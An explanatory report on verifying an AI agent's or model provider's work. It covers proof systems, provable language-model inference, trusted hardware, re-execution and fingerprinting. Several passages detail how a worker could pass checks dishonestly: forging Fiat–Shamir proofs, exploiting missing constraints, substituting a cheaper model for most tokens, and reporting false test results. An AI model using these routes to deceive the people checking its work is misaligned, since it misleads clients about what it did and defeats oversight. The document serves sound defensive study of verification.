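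A SNARK is called an "argument" because, unlike GKR, it is sound only against provers with too little computing power to break the hash function. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must actually have the trace. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, shows why this matters. A hash is much shorter than the data it covers, so for almost any Merkle root, some set of values probably exists that would make a false entry look valid. B must therefore show that it has suitable data, not just that such data exist.

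"Succinct" refers to the length of the proof, and a short proof is not always quick to check. a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* mentions designs with small proofs whose checking time grows in proportion to the size of the computation. Such designs would save A storage but hardly any work.

With a suitable SNARK, B could prove that A's own 40 tests ran on code with a certain hash and that all passed. If the proof were zero-knowledge, B could provide it before handing over the code. Unlike a log, the proof would prevent B from reporting tests that it never ran. As with a TLSNotary transcript, though, the proof would be of little use if B had written the tests itself.

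### Where false proofs come from

Kim divides the security of a proof system into three parts: the protocol must be sound, the equations must match the program exactly, and the commitment must hold the prover to one set of data. The software that checks the proof must also be correct and must refer to the right program. For example, a verifier that skipped the last step of sumcheck, the comparison with $g(10,4)$, would have accepted the claim of 18.

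It is easy to make a mistake when translating a computation into equations. Suppose the programmer leaves out $b(b-1) = 0$ in the refund example. B can then set $b = 2$ and "prove" a refund of 60 on a charge of 30. The remaining equation holds, so the proof passes every time, however large the field is. As Kim puts it, the protocol then proves a weaker statement than intended with probability one. If the programmer instead adds an equation that the job doesn't require, B may do the job correctly and still be unable to produce a proof.

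Modular arithmetic can also make false sums provable. Modulo 97, 50 plus 50 is 3, so a careless translation would let B prove that two payments of 50 add up to 3. In a language model, one ordinary step can add up 32,768 products and reach about $2^{29}$, which is close to Sable's prime of about $2^{31}$. Solberg therefore attaches limits to every equation so that neither side can pass the prime and wrap around.

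Bugs in deployed systems are common enough that there is a research literature on them. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 141 actual vulnerabilities in SNARK implementations. It argues that a security proof for the design does not establish that the software is secure, contrary to the common view that SNARKs are "just math". Soundness bugs are a particular problem for holding workers to account, because a forged proof passes the same check as an honest one and A has no reason to look further.

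Mistakes in implementing Fiat–Shamir can also let a malicious user forge proofs. The security company Trail of Bits found such mistakes in several proof systems and named this type of flaw Frozen Heart. One common cause is leaving part of the claim out of the hash. Suppose B's challenges depend on its messages but not on the four numbers. B claims a sum of 18 and sends $6X + 6$ and then $30 + 6Y$, which both pass A's checks. If the challenges are 10 and 4, the final check requires $g(10,4) = 54$. B then changes the last number from 6 to 47. The new polynomial, $2x + 42xy + 3$, has the value 54 at (10,4), so A accepts a proof that 3, 3, 5 and 47 add up to 18, although they add up to 58. B had little choice about the 47, and Trail of Bits likewise describes forged proofs of random statements, but an attacker can still make money from a proof of a random false statement.

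These are programming errors, and programmers can fix them. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found a weakness in the Fiat–Shamir method itself. Its security proofs usually treat the hash function as perfectly random. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that this idealisation can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure. A real hash function is a short program, and another program can contain a copy of it. Khovratovich and colleagues built a program that computes the challenges for its own proof as it runs. They could then prove a false output for that program under a standard GKR-based system, whichever hash function the system used. They also showed how to rewrite any program, without changing what it computes, so that the system accepts a false proof about it.

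It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks, because the situations are still highly contrived. That seems reasonable when A chooses the program. If B supplies it, B is in a position to contrive such a situation, and A would have to check how the program works as well as what it computes.

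One response is to have a computer check the security argument. Kim lists several projects that have done this for sumcheck or GKR in the proof checkers Isabelle and Lean. Some prove that the equations match the program, while one starts from a circuit that users must trust. Such proofs may also need extra assumptions. The hash function in Kim's own system is not collision resistant, meaning that somebody can find two inputs with the same hash, so Kim separately assumes that nobody can open one position in the tree to two different values. Even with a machine-checked protocol, the software that A runs may contain bugs.

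### Did the results of October 2026 weaken these assumptions?

In October 2026, AI models overturned several long-standing conjectures about how hard certain problems are. Sumcheck and GKR don't depend on these conjectures, because both are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. SNARKs are more vulnerable to such results because they rely on hash functions or other cryptographic tools that nobody has proved secure. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022), no function in use has been proved to be one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers trust the functions that people have tried and failed to break for years.

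The most relevant of the October results is the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Finding an input with a given hash can be turned into a 3-SAT puzzle, so a fast enough method for 3-SAT would break every hash function. The new method is far too slow for that. *The Mathocalypse* and later posts by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) give its running time for a puzzle with $n$ variables as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. A puzzle that encodes the hash function SHA-256 has more than 10,000 variables. Ignoring constants, the formula gives well over $2^{3000}$ steps, while trying inputs one by one takes about $2^{256}$.

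The researchers closest to the result were also calm about its practical effects. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, called the refutation "still a theoretical result" but said it might lead to much more efficient computing. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, expected that almost no one would see immediate consequences. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the results that came out earlier in the month. None of these remarks is specifically about SNARKs. Aaronson also noticed that cryptography was missing from OpenAI's list of solved problems, and had heard that AI companies were starting to test whether their models could break important cryptographic tools.

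A few weeks later, on November 30, Anthropic published some of that work, an attack on lattice problems, which underlie two newer encryption and signature standards. The attack needs a quantum computer and, at the key sizes in use, more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yael Tauman Kalai, who co-invented GKR, was among the 21 cryptographers who reviewed it. She told Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* that nothing had changed for real-world security, but that "we should really think very hard about the assumptions we are using." Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, similarly distinguishes weakening a hardness assumption from breaking a standard. A proof that P = NP would mean that every puzzle whose answers can be checked quickly can also, in theory, be solved quickly. Even that would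 threaten cryptography only if the resulting methods were efficient in practice.

More attacks may follow. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency on December 2. A day later, Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Many digital signatures and the commitments in some SNARKs rely on elliptic curves, while Sable's commitments use only hashes. If elliptic curves are the weak point, B's signature on its log could become worthless before a proof like Sable's does. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice attack recommend systems that let users quickly replace a single scheme if it fails. That is harder when the verifier is part of a smart contract that nobody can change.

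## Can anyone prove which language model produced an answer, and at what cost?

A test suite is an ordinary program, so a SNARK can prove that it ran correctly. But agent B's repair comes from a language model, and agent A may have paid for an expensive model and received the work of a cheap one. To rule this out, B would have to prove the model's computation, which takes billions of multiplications per token.

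zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, brought this within reach for fairly large models. According to Solberg, it proved runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that define a model) in under fifteen minutes each. It used sumcheck for the matrix multiplications and lookup tables for most of the rest. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, object that zkLLM covered only parts of the computation. Their own system proves every token of a reply, but at only 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3.

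A language model writes a reply slowly, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. DeepProve does not have to prove this process, because once the reply exists, a single pass over the whole text gives the model's prediction at every position. The prover only has to show that these predictions lead to the reply.

By November 2026, two faster systems, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, could prove runs of much larger models on a single graphics processor (GPU). Both modify the model's arithmetic and work only on texts of limited length. A third system, FlashProve-Next, keeps the original arithmetic but checks only random samples of it.

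### Why ordinary arithmetic resists proof

Language models normally compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the two 4s are added first, they make 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

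A GPU may add floating-point numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, so the same model can give the same candidate words slightly different scores from one run to the next. This rarely matters, but when two words are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer. A proof needs an exact statement of what the program computes, and floating-point inference (running a model to get an answer) doesn't provide one.

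The usual remedy is an integer model, a version of the network rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. Suppose the network multiplies a weight of 0.73 by an input of 1.9. An integer version could store both in units of 1/64, as 47 and 122. Their product, 5,734, represents 5,734/4,096, or about 1.400, while the exact answer is 1.387. The result is slightly off, but every machine gets 5,734, and adding whole numbers in any order gives the same total.

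Some steps, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, can't easily be written as additions and multiplications. The integer model looks up the results of these steps in a table, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries and finds almost no loss of accuracy.

### Is the integer model still the same model?

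Rounding everything to whole numbers changes some of the model's output. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with the original on Wikipedia text. When both choose the highest-scoring token, they agree at 86.3% of positions. Versions of the same model compressed to 8 bits by two standard methods agree with the original at 95.5% and 93.9%.

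A different token is not necessarily a worse one. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% against 88.6% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Replacing the lookup table for probabilities with exact values brought no improvement, so the table doesn't explain the loss. About a third of the gap in predicting text comes from storing "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine which earlier words matter, in 8 bits. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits would lengthen proving by 30% for a text of 4,096 tokens and by 68% for one of 16,384.

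The integer version can also behave differently in ways that a score doesn't show. On the arithmetic problems, the original Qwen3-32B opened 92 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, while its integer version opened 527 that way. If A chose a model because of its published test results, A would want new tests of the integer version, because the proof refers to that version.

FlashProve has a similar problem. Solberg cites mismatches between its integer model and the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies written in ordinary floating point matched the integer model's first choice at every position. This is about what one would expect, since if mismatches were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies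 would match throughout. An honest provider therefore cannot serve customers in floating point and afterwards produce an exact proof for the integer model. It has to serve the integer model or accept a looser test.

### How much of the reply does a proof cover?

Sable covers every token in the reply, the point where the reply stops, and any random choices along the way. Models often pick among likely words at random, so a dishonest provider could generate many replies and keep the one it liked. Sable draws the random numbers from a seed that depends on a value the client supplies, so the provider can't choose them.

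On one GPU, Sable proves the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. For the models Solberg tested, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the integer model. The proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Because Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, the system suits models whose weights are already public.

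FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. It hides the model's weights. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion parameters, and FlashProve's work grows with that smaller number.

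*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve runs at 111 tokens per second on one H100, a common data-center GPU, when it handles requests in batches of 24, but at 17 for a single request. A single window of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about a minute. That is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Each FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, and A could check it in 17 seconds on a processor with 24 threads, without a GPU. The provider first spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment to the weights, which lasts for about 16 million requests.

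Proving takes about 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used serving program, needs to process the same text as a prompt (the model's input). Models process prompts faster than they generate text, so the ratio would be lower if it were measured against the GPU time needed to produce a full reply. Sable's ratio of 41 to 50 is relative to its own integer engine, so the two ratios can't be used to judge which system is more efficient.

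By default, FlashProve checks one token per request and proves that it is the model's first choice after the text in the window. The proof takes the earlier text as given, so B could have a cheap model write the first 499 tokens of a reply, ask the committed model for the 500th, and obtain a valid proof for that token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply. The researchers measured no loss of speed with it, but it also accepts tokens that weren't the first choice. Neither setting checks random sampling, and Solberg notes that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply.

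Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. The fast C++ verifier has no formal guarantee, although it gave the same result as a slower Lean verifier on every test proof. The system also reveals the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights, according to Infobae. Ticong describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact, with no announced plan to use it in Anthropic's commercial services.

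### Checking samples of the real computation

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that proving an integer model is the wrong goal because providers run floating-point models. The two eventually diverge, and an honest provider then cannot produce a proof. The failure can also leak information, since it depends on numbers inside the model that the provider wants to keep secret.

Song's design lets the server run as usual, in four steps:

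1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights it really uses, their number formats, any hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens.
2. The server answers the request in ordinary floating point and records intermediate values.
3. Afterwards, a separate program commits to the recorded values, and a hash selects random pieces of the computation and random tokens to check.
4. The program recomputes each selected piece from its recorded inputs and proves that the recorded output is within the rounding error possible for that piece.

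Each check starts from recorded inputs, so small rounding differences cannot build up over dozens of layers. Song found no false rejections in about 3.8 million such checks on five models.

The guarantee limits the share of the computation that falls outside the permitted rounding error and the share of tokens that break the rule for choosing them. Both thresholds are 0.5 by default. If half the computation is bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is $0.5^{105}$. Song allows for a provider that makes $2^{64}$ attempts, and its chance of success is still below $2^{-40}$. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 requires increasing each group of samples from 105 to 691, since $0.9^{691}$ is about as small as $0.5^{105}$, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as long.

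According to Song, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass at the default setting. The argument for such a loose threshold is that the usual frauds are crude. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of the computation wrong, and a provider that mixed two models token by token would have to keep both running and would save at most half. The threshold is reasonable for catching a swapped model but less reassuring for a bug fix, where a few changed tokens can turn a correct refund into a wrong one. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system does not protect against.

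The system is also less developed for large models. Song's proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller than Sable's, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation checked | Integer version of the model | Integer version of the model | The ordinary floating-point run |
| What a valid proof shows | The committed model produced the whole reply, including its random choices and its end | By default, one token is the committed model's first choice after the given text | By default, less than half of the computation and less than half of the tokens break the rules |
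| What could still be wrong | The integer version may answer differently from the original | Another model may have written the rest of the reply | The provider may have changed a small part of the reply |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reported proving time | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 225 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 450 seconds for a proof with a 0.6-billion-parameter model |

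Song also explicitly excludes whether tool outputs are true. This matters for agents because much of what they read comes from tools such as test programs and databases. Sable and FlashProve don't establish that tool outputs are true either, since both start from whatever prompt the model received. If B's harness tells the model that a failed test passed, as in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, B can still prove that the right model responded to the false report.

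### The price of proving a million-token run

A long coding job can easily involve a million tokens of instructions, files, test results and replies. At FlashProve's 111 tokens per second, proving them all would take about 2.5 hours on one GPU. Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents for 92.5 seconds works out to about $2.49 per GPU-hour. If an H100 costs the same, the 977 proofs would cost about $6 in total and take up 18 GB.

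However, those 977 proofs would not cover the actual run. An agent editing line 40 of a file may be relying on an instruction it read 300,000 tokens earlier, but a proof with a 1,024-token window shows what the model would write after seeing only the last few paragraphs.

Longer windows cost more per token because of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sable's measurements make it possible to separate this cost from the rest. Four texts of 4,096 tokens take 253 seconds together, while one text of 16,384 tokens, the same total, takes 398. The single text needs four times as much attention and the same amount of everything else. If attention accounts for all of the extra time, the proving time in seconds for a text of $n$ tokens is roughly

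$$t(n) = 205\,m + 193\,m^2, \qquad m = \frac{n}{16{,}384}.$$

At 16,384 tokens, attention takes 193 of the 398 seconds, consistent with Solberg's statement that it is about half of the work. The table below applies the formula to a million tokens, assuming Sable's model and GPU, the same hourly price, and an agent that starts afresh whenever its context (the text it can take into account) is full.

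| Context length | GPU time for a million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 4.3 hours | 11 dollars |
| 16,384 tokens | 6.7 hours | 17 dollars |
| 131,072 tokens | 30 hours | 74 dollars |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 203 hours | about 500 dollars |

The first two rows are based on measured times. The other two extend the formula well beyond anything Solberg tested and ignore memory limits, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. The figures would also differ for other models. One that limits how far back attention reaches would need less computation at long contexts, and a larger one would probably need more.

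The estimate also assumes that B proves each stretch of text once, but agents usually call a model many times and resend the conversation with each call. If B makes 200 calls and each adds 5,000 tokens, the final transcript has a million tokens, but the prompts and replies of all the calls total about 100 million. B can avoid proving much of the same text repeatedly by proving the finished transcript in one pass, but only if B never edits or shortens the earlier text.

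If A's fee of 10 is in dollars, even the lowest cost in the table exceeds it. Proving a single 4,096-token request would cost 6.4 cents, about a fifth of the average 30-cent payment between agents. Such a proof makes more sense for one important decision than for a whole coding job.

### A wrong answer can have a valid proof

Knowing which model answered is useful if somebody has already tested that model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of discussions among researchers, gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a company is still running the version that outside evaluators examined. For a closed model, the commitment works as a fingerprint that the evaluator and the customer can compare. It would also expose resellers that offer one model and serve another, provided buyers insisted on proofs covering the whole reply.

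A false answer can have a valid proof, as menow.fr's *Anthropic veut prouver quelle IA vous répond, sans dévoiler son modèle* points out. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B got 12% of 1,319 arithmetic problems wrong, or about 158. Sable could prove that the model wrote each of those wrong answers, and the proofs would pass the same check as those for correct answers.

A better model is more likely to produce a good repair, so proof that B used one is some evidence about the work. That evidence is weak for any particular repair, because even a perfect proof establishes only that this model wrote this answer. If the model writes the faulty rule about identical payments, the rule is still faulty even if B can prove that the model produced every token of it.

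## What do cheaper checks give up?

A full proof of a language model's run takes far more computing than the run itself. Agent A can get evidence about agent B's run with much less computing by trusting a chip, having a second worker repeat the job, comparing a few intermediate numbers or inspecting a random part of a committed record. But A then has to trust somebody else or accept that some kinds of cheating will go undetected.

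### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that signs a statement of which code it is running. A's evidence comes from a chain of four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. While the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software that it loads.
3. The chip signs the final hash, called the measurement.
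4. A checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the code it expects.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a chain of this kind that protects customers' data and the company's model weights. A separate server compares the software's measurement with the approved one and releases the decryption keys only if the two match, so altered software can't decrypt the data.

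The model runs in the usual way, so there is no proof to compute. But language models run mostly on GPUs and similar accelerators, and in June 2025 some of these did not fully support the technique. Anthropic's design therefore puts a small trusted program in front of the accelerator and relies on the data-center companies for physical security. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems are also typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

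A must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including their handling of the keys. According to the workshop account, these chips also offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which is a problem when B's company owns the machine and so has physical access to it. Anyone who extracts a signing key can sign a statement that the approved code is running while the machine runs something else, and A's check will pass. Enclosures that record tampering make this harder, but someone A trusts has to inspect them.

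Even an intact chip only identifies the code, so it will also sign for a program that contains the faulty payment rule.

### Settling a dispute one step at a time

Re-execution needs no special chip. Suppose A gives the same day-long test run to B and to another worker, D, and they report different results. A cannot repeat the whole run to find out who is wrong, but it can repeat one step, so B and D search for the first step where their runs differ.

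Both of them hash the state of the program, meaning everything in its memory, at the points A asks about. For a run of 16 steps, the search might go like this:

| Round | Hashes compared after step | Do they match? | First difference is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | yes | steps 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | no | steps 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | yes | steps 11 and 12 |
| 4 | 11 | no | step 11 |

B and D agree on the state before step 11 but not on the state after it, so A runs that step to see who is wrong. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a run of $n$ steps takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Thirty rounds are enough for a billion steps, since $2^{30}$ is about 1.07 billion.

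*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a system in which a worker posts a result to the Ethereum blockchain and anyone may challenge it. If nobody does, the worker collects the payment. If somebody does, the two sides narrow the dispute to one step of the computation, which Ethereum's computers then run. Those computers could not run the whole job, because their combined capacity for checking transactions is only about that of a smartphone, by Teutsch and Reitwießner's estimate.

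Language models need a different search, because their state takes up many gigabytes and hashing it after every step would be slow. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) searches in two phases. In a dispute over training, the workers first compare hashes of occasional snapshots, then rerun the disputed stretch with more frequent snapshots until they find the first step that differs. With 20 snapshots at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training. In the second phase, they compare the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications. The referee may have to run one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The same method works for inference.

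The guarantee holds if at least one worker is honest. If B and D both lie but give different answers, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong answer. If they give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute. This could easily happen if one company secretly controls both.

Every job also has to run at least twice. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs that took at least 10,000 times as much computing as the job itself, but Sable has since narrowed the gap considerably. A client can save more by hiring a second worker only for a random sample of jobs, or only when someone challenges a result.

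### Getting the same answer twice

This kind of dispute procedure needs determinism, meaning that the same program and input always give exactly the same result. If two honest workers add floating-point numbers in different orders, their hashes differ, and the referee will find one of them at fault. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the highest-scoring token.

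Arun and colleagues solve this with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of the additions on every type of GPU. It increased running time by 58% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on one A100 GPU, and by 98% for a model with 8 billion on an A100 with more memory. Two workers together therefore use between three and four times the computing time of one ordinary run. At the time, RepOps worked only in 32-bit arithmetic and on a single GPU, while commercial services commonly use shorter number formats and spread large models over several GPUs.

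*EigenAI* (2026) takes a simpler route and requires every worker to use the same type of GPU. If somebody challenges a result, a network of verifiers reruns the job and checks the worker's signed receipt.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that runs of ordinary inference software on Nvidia GPUs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when they used the same GPU type, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The only remaining randomness came from a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

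Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service runs, so a provider would need to record only one extra number for each run of the model, the batch size. Earlier methods of making results independent of the batch size reduced throughput by about 20%. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia GPU types on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a model with 4 billion parameters. A verifier may therefore not need the same GPU as B, but it still needs the weights and an honest description of B's setup.

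If exact re-execution becomes practical, A can tell whether B ran the agreed model on the agreed input. But D's run will also repeat any mistake the model made in B's run.

### Comparing fingerprints

Some methods tolerate rounding differences instead of eliminating them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. Rounding changes large activations less than small ones, so once every 32 tokens the worker records the 128 largest in the last layer and packs their positions and values into a 258-byte polynomial.

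The verifier then runs the same model over the finished text and compares the numbers. One pass covers the whole text, so checking is much faster than generating. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC to check text that untrusted computers generated for training a model, reports a speedup of up to 100 times.

In their own tests, Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and missed no altered model or prompt. They rejected a run if more than 38 of the 128 numbers had the wrong order of magnitude in binary. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 such mismatches, and runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67. But the margin was slim when the provider used 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, and they say that detecting slight changes to the prompt or the weights would require a more sensitive test.

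A more serious gap is that the fingerprint does not show which model wrote the text. B could have a cheap model write the repair, run the expensive model over it once, and submit genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a cheat gains little, because it must still run the right model. That seems too optimistic, since the speedup that helps the verifier also means this single pass costs B much less than generating the text with the expensive model.

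Their main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens instead. If B and the verifier use the same random seed, B has almost no freedom, and more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. When they don't match, the verifier measures by how much B's token should have lost:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $t^*$ is B's token and $\hat t$ is the one the verifier would have chosen. The model gives each token a score $\ell$, the seed determines the random number $g$, and the temperature $T$ sets how much the randomness counts. If the verifier's token has a total of 7.2, rounding could explain a total of 7.1 for B's token but is unlikely to explain 2.1.

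One token is rarely enough, so the verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens. The table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with false alarms kept below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used another random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
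| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the model's memory of earlier text to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method missed the change in temperature because the honest runs came from two types of GPU, and the differences between them hid the change. When the provider and verifier used the same type, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. A variant that compares compressed activations detected the 4-bit weights within 4 tokens and the 8-bit memory within 16, but like TOPLOC, it cannot show how the provider chose the tokens.

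Token-DiFR checks a large batch of tokens as a whole, so one altered refund figure in a long repair could easily go unnoticed. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't check closed models. Without a shared seed, a client can still test a provider by asking it always to choose the highest-scoring token, but a dishonest provider could use the real model only for such requests.

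A high score does not necessarily mean fraud either. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered the same Llama model. Two of the three that differed most from the reference were using an older conversation format, which probably explained much of the difference.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a client to check the model without running it. The client hides three test tokens in an encrypted prompt and compares the model's scores for them with scores that a trusted party computed earlier. Rounding changed the scores by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of extra training changed them by at least 471. But a provider that leaves out one random token from a prompt of 100 plus the three test tokens still passes 97% of the time. The method also works only with encryption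 that lets the provider run the model on text it cannot read, which is slow.

### Opening a random path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that doesn't require the verifier to run the model. The provider commits to the weights in advance and to every activation for each request. The verifier picks a value in the output layer at random and asks the provider to open it, along with the activations and weights that produced it. If the arithmetic is right, the verifier picks one of those activations at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input.

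The path starts at the output because two similar models differ mainly in their later layers. A check at a random place in an early layer would often pass even if the provider had used the wrong model.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, against 388.3 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM on the same computer. Checking took about 12 milliseconds instead of 2.36 seconds. The commitment-based proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB against 183 kB, and it reveals some of the model's weights. Newer full proofs such as Sable are faster than zkLLM but still far slower than committing to the activations.

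The guarantee is much weaker, however. It applies when a provider runs a noticeably different model and commits to what that model actually computed. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations that would fit the right model, but every attempt failed, including one tested on about 3.5 million paths. This suggests that those particular attacks don't work, but the researchers warn that stronger ones may exist.

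A provider that runs the right model but changes a single number is much harder to catch. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change, so the verifier would need about 2,840 paths for an even chance of finding it. Like FlashProve-Next, the method is better at catching a swapped model than a small change to one repair.

### Who bothers to check?

Every method that relies on challenges or audits needs someone to check the work. Suppose a check costs 1 and catching a bad job pays 20. If a share $p$ of jobs is bad, a checker earns $20p - 1$ per check on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 5%. Below that level, nobody who works for profit will check, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

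Workers who notice that nobody is checking can start to cheat, until there are enough bad jobs to make checking worthwhile again. In this simple model, the share of bad jobs settles at about 5%. A heavier penalty for workers doesn't reduce that share, because it leaves the checkers' profit unchanged, but fewer checks are then needed to keep workers at that level. A larger reward for checkers does reduce the share, to 0.5% if a catch pays 200.

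Adding checkers can make the problem worse. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) analyses a system in which checkers who find the same false claim split the reward. If a second checker always looks at the same jobs, each gets only 10 for finding a false claim, and the threshold rises to 10%. The dilemma mainly affects outsiders, because a client that would suffer from a bad repair already has a reason to check.

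Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that paying people to check gives them no reason to do it properly, and that paying them for errors works only if they expect to find some. To give checkers errors to find, Truebit occasionally requires a worker to submit a wrong answer, pays the worker for doing so, and gives a large prize to whoever finds it.

Truebit's design forces about one error per thousand jobs. With the numbers above and no other cheating, a check that costs 1 is worthwhile only if the prize is more than 1,000, or a hundred times A's fee. With a prize of 20, Truebit would have to force errors in 5% of jobs. Either way, the prizes cost at least 1 per job on average, as much as paying for a check every time. Forced errors therefore don't make checking cheaper, but they do ensure that the money goes to people who really checked.

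The large prizes also attract people who hope to win them without doing the work, for example by getting a tip from the worker. Teutsch and Reitwießner call this the system's "Achilles' heel". *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) argues that verifiers might still be tempted not to check, and proposes replacing the prizes with a system in which several workers must each submit an answer.

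Similar proposals exist for optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside the main blockchain and accept the results unless somebody disputes them. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) concludes that such systems must reward checking, or punish inaction, whether or not the checker finds anything. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes testing validators at random times and fining those who answer late or wrongly.

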